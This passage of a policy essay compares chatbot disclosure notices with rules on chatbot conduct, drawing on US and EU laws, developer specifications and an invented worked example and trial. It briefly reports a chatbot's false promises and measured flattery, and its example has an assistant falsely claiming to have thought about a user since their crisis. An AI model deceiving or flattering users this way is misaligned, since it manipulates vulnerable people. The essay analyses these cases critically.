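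New York has considered a broader bill, S7263, which would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Gonzalez, its sponsor, argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that a chatbot should be held to the same standard as a person who pretends to be a doctor. The bill was with the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and Gonzalez introduced another with the same title in August.

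S7263 sets unusually exact requirements for its notice that users are talking to an AI. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the notice must be in the language the chatbot is using and no smaller than the largest other text on the website. A bigger notice is easier to see, but that may not change what people do, since investors who saw and recognised the standard warning about past performance still chased past returns.

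The bill is much vaguer about advice. A critic in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that it covers much more than impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. This matters for reliance because a company that feared liability might refuse to explain a lease to someone who can't afford a lawyer.

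### What a notice is for

Legislators and companies use much the same sentence for different purposes, and a notice that fails at one may succeed at another.

Some people want reminders to change how users relate to a chatbot. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this. If he is right, people who see reminders should become less attached, but no long trial has tested this. In the short experiment on flattery, the banner saying the chatbot was not human made no significant difference, and critics say reminders could do harm.

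A notice can also serve users' right to know that they are talking to an AI. If 990 of 1,000 users already knew this and a notice informed the other 10, average reliance would hardly change, and a trial that measured only reliance would probably find no effect. The notice would still have served its purpose, because those 10 people had a right to the information. Researchers could test whether a notice informs people by asking users what they are talking to.

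Preventing deception is a related but more demanding aim. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes SB 243 as protecting users from being misled about the nature of their interactions. A disclosure at the start of a conversation can't do that alone if the chatbot later claims to be a person. To measure deception, researchers would have to ask users again after the conversation what they believe about it, including whether anyone is monitoring it.

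According to the compliance company TrustArc, the duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act are meant to reduce deception, support informed decisions and help people calibrate their trust. Telling people that they are talking to an AI is least likely to help with calibration, because the notice is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

Companies may also hope that a notice will limit their liability. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this protection seems limited, and that a company's marketing can undo the scepticism its disclaimer is meant to create. They cite the US Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence and had to pay $193,000. In the cases it covers, New York's S7263 would not let companies waive liability by giving the required notice. Where the law is less clear, a company has reason to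 keep a notice even if it changes nobody's behaviour, because it might help in court.

### What developers specify

Laws set minimum duties for companies. A model specification goes into much more detail about the replies themselves.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, written for its Claude models, is mostly about conduct. A business that builds on Claude may give it another name and personality, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The word "sincerely" separates a real question from a line in a story, which Character.AI's disclaimer could not do. Claude should express as much confidence as the evidence justifies and avoid needless caveats. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while helping them find other sources. Users can ask it to stop suggesting professional help, as long as there are no signs of risk.

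In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does. On medical, legal and financial questions, they should give useful information, keep any disclaimer short and recommend a professional where appropriate. They should also support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

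Both documents fit the experimental evidence better than a permanent footer does, because they call for expressing doubt where it matters rather than adding a caveat to every answer. There is less evidence for their instructions on emotional reliance. No published trial appears to have tested whether a chatbot that encourages other relationships leads its users to spend more time with friends.

A developer's specification also does not guarantee that the model will behave as described. ChatGPT's false promises to Allan Brooks and the flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured both show why a specification needs two kinds of test, although neither case was itself a test of a specification. One kind checks whether the model follows the rule, and the other checks whether people are better off when it does.

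### Specifying words or conduct

A rule can specify what a chatbot should say, such as that it is not a therapist, and also what it should do, such as how to respond when someone returns every night in distress.

A fixed notice is probably the best tool available for telling people that they are talking to an AI. It costs almost nothing to add, and everyone sees the same words. An auditor can open the app on 100 phones and count how many show the notice. The company does not have to read or classify private conversations, and nobody has to decide how much comfort an adult should take from a machine.

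From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many of those users contacted one. A company could increase this easily counted figure by showing referrals to people who show no sign of crisis. California's Adam's Law goes a little further. It requires disclosures that a child is likely to notice and understand, and operators must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. In the stage model of warnings, these tests cover noticing and understanding, but not behaviour.

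The argument for setting rules on how an AI behaves is that the rest of the conversation, especially flattery, often influences users more than a disclaimer does. A rule about flattery addresses that influence directly, and it can apply when a user asks for reassurance.

But conduct is hard to define. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Suppose a 16-year-old in New York asks a chatbot which of two opening sentences is better for an essay. The answer "I prefer the second" looks like a personal opinion, which the law forbids. "The second is clearer" may be allowed, although it would probably influence the student just as much.

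Broad rules can also remove useful help. The Business Council, a New York business group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill would cover educational and research tools that benefit minors every day. The group represents companies that would have to comply, but its objection is worth testing. If a company responded by blocking everyone under 18, minors could no longer depend emotionally on its chatbot, but they would also lose its help with homework.

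Rules that depend on a user's condition also require the chatbot to detect that condition, which is another problem. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 users are becoming harmfully dependent, and a detector finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It would flag 585 people, of whom only about 15% (90/585) had the problem. A gentle question would do little harm to the 495 people flagged by mistake, but many of them would lose something they valued if the chatbot became cold or forgot what they had told it.

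Conduct rules can become paternalistic here. Two adults might both talk to a chatbot every night, one because they have stopped answering friends' calls and the other because they work shifts and their friends are asleep. A rule that treats nightly use as harmful would be wrong about the second person. For adults, a better rule would respond to signs of distress or withdrawal and let them decline what the chatbot suggests.

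### A worked example

In an invented example, a general assistant for adults has a warm tone and remembers earlier conversations. The small print under its typing box reads "not therapy". In March, a user tells it about suicidal thoughts. In June, after a breakup, the user comes back every night, and one night asks for help getting to sleep. The assistant replies that it has been thinking about the user since March.

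The user may find this remark comforting, but it is untrue and uses a past crisis to create a sense of closeness. The label "not therapy" does not prevent it, because a friend who is not a therapist could say the same thing.

A word rule for this assistant might read:

> At the start of the first conversation each day, and whenever a user first mentions a mental health problem, the chatbot should display this notice, with the crisis line's number included: "This is an AI, not a therapist. Nobody monitors this chat. If you might be in danger, call your local crisis line."

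The second sentence would have to be true. If staff do review some conversations, the notice should state when they do and how long the review takes.

A conduct rule might read:

1. If the user asks whether you are human, a therapist or able to alert anyone, answer directly and truthfully.
2. Acknowledge the user's feelings. Do not claim to have feelings, to have missed the user or to need them.
3. Use what you remember of a past crisis to make the present answer safer or more useful, not to show closeness. Let the user see and delete these memories.
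4. If the user has come back in distress on three days in a week, ask once whether anyone else knows, and offer to help them contact someone. Do not ask again for a week unless the danger seems greater. Keep helping whatever they answer.
5. When particular advice is doubtful, identify the doubtful part and explain how to check it.
6. If the user may be in immediate danger, give the crisis number, encourage them to contact someone nearby, and do not end the conversation.

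Under the conduct rule, the assistant would still be warm and remember earlier conversations. It could help the user settle for the night and, because of what it learned in March, avoid suggesting sleep medication. It could also ask whether a friend knows how hard the nights have been.

Both drafts mix evidence with judgement, as the table shows.

| Part of the draft | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
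| "Not a therapist" | General notices have had weak effects, and no experiment has isolated this phrase | Users should know it in any case |
| "Nobody monitors this chat" | Specific warnings with an easy action tend to work better than general ones | This is the misconception most worth correcting |
| Truthful answers | Individual cases in which false answers eased justified doubts | A sincere question deserves a true answer |
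| No claimed feelings | Relationship-seeking increased attachment, but the trial changed many features together | That much attachment is worth preventing |
| Limits on memory | Little measurable effect over four weeks | A past crisis should not be a means of building closeness |
| Three days, then one question | None | The threshold, the wording and the week's wait |
| Doubt about particular advice | Doubt helps people spot errors when it tracks them | How much doubt is worth mentioning |

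The rule against claiming to have feelings has to cover mild claims as well as strong ones, because attachment peaked at a moderate setting in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

The conduct rule would also need changes for minors. In New York, a chatbot could not use a 17-year-old's disclosure from March. Asking whether anyone else knows might also count as an unsolicited question about emotions, although the company could argue that the question responds directly to the user's distress. In California, the chatbot could use information necessary for the child's safety, and the question would be consistent with the state's rule against discouraging children from talking to a suitable adult.

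### Testing the two rules on users

Researchers could test the word rule by randomly assigning adults who already use the assistant for emotional support to see either the old small print or the new notice. They would ask participants a day later, and again after four weeks, whether the assistant is a therapist and whether anyone would see a message about an emergency. Suppose 60% of people with the small print thought someone would see such a message, compared with 20% with the notice. The notice would have corrected a dangerous belief, even if everyone kept using the assistant as before.

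Before a trial with people, researchers need to test whether the model follows the conduct rule. If it followed the rule only half the time, researchers could not tell from a disappointing trial whether the rule was bad or the training had failed. Simulated users could talk to the model over several simulated weeks, with some asking for more affection and others briefly mentioning a past crisis. Raters who did not know which version of the model had produced each conversation would judge whether it kept to each clause of the rule.

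The trial on people could then compare four groups, with neither rule, only the word rule, only the conduct rule, or both. Researchers would track participants' distress, emotional dependence and contact with other people. They would also need to measure whether participants acted on the assistant's suggestions and whether those suggestions were sound. Personal advice has no standard set of correct answers, but clinicians who didn't know which group each participant was in could rate each suggestion as sound, unsound or impossible to judge. Going to bed at a regular time might be sound, while stopping a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor would usually be unsound.

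The invented results below cover three groups of 1,000 people each. Each person received one sound suggestion and one unsound one.

| | Neither rule | Word rule | Conduct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the sound suggestion | 600 | 570 | 585 |
| Acted on the unsound suggestion | 100 | 92 | 60 |
| Useful reliance lost | – | 30 | 15 |
| Harmful reliance prevented | – | 8 | 40 |

Whether a rule is worth having depends on how bad it is to follow an unsound suggestion, compared with how good it is to follow a sound one. If that ratio is w, then:

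net benefit = (w × harmful reliance prevented) − useful reliance lost

With these figures, the word rule is worthwhile only if following an unsound suggestion does more than 3.75 times (30/8) as much harm as following a sound one does good. The conduct rule is worthwhile if that ratio is above 0.375 (15/40). Even the word rule might be worthwhile if the unsound suggestions could lead someone to stop their medication, but it would not be if they were about which herbal tea to drink.

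The trial can estimate how many people fall into each row, but it can't determine what w should be. Researchers should agree on w with clinicians and users before seeing the results, or they may choose a value that favours the rule they prefer. The calculation should also include comfort. If people under the conduct rule slept worse because the assistant felt less like a friend, that would count against the rule even if they followed better advice.

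A company that tested the whole conduct rule at once could not tell which of its six clauses mattered. The question about other people is the clause most likely to annoy users or drive them to another app, and its timing is based only on judgement. The company could randomise that clause separately, keep the others fixed, and drop the question if users who were asked it were no more likely to contact anyone than users who were not.
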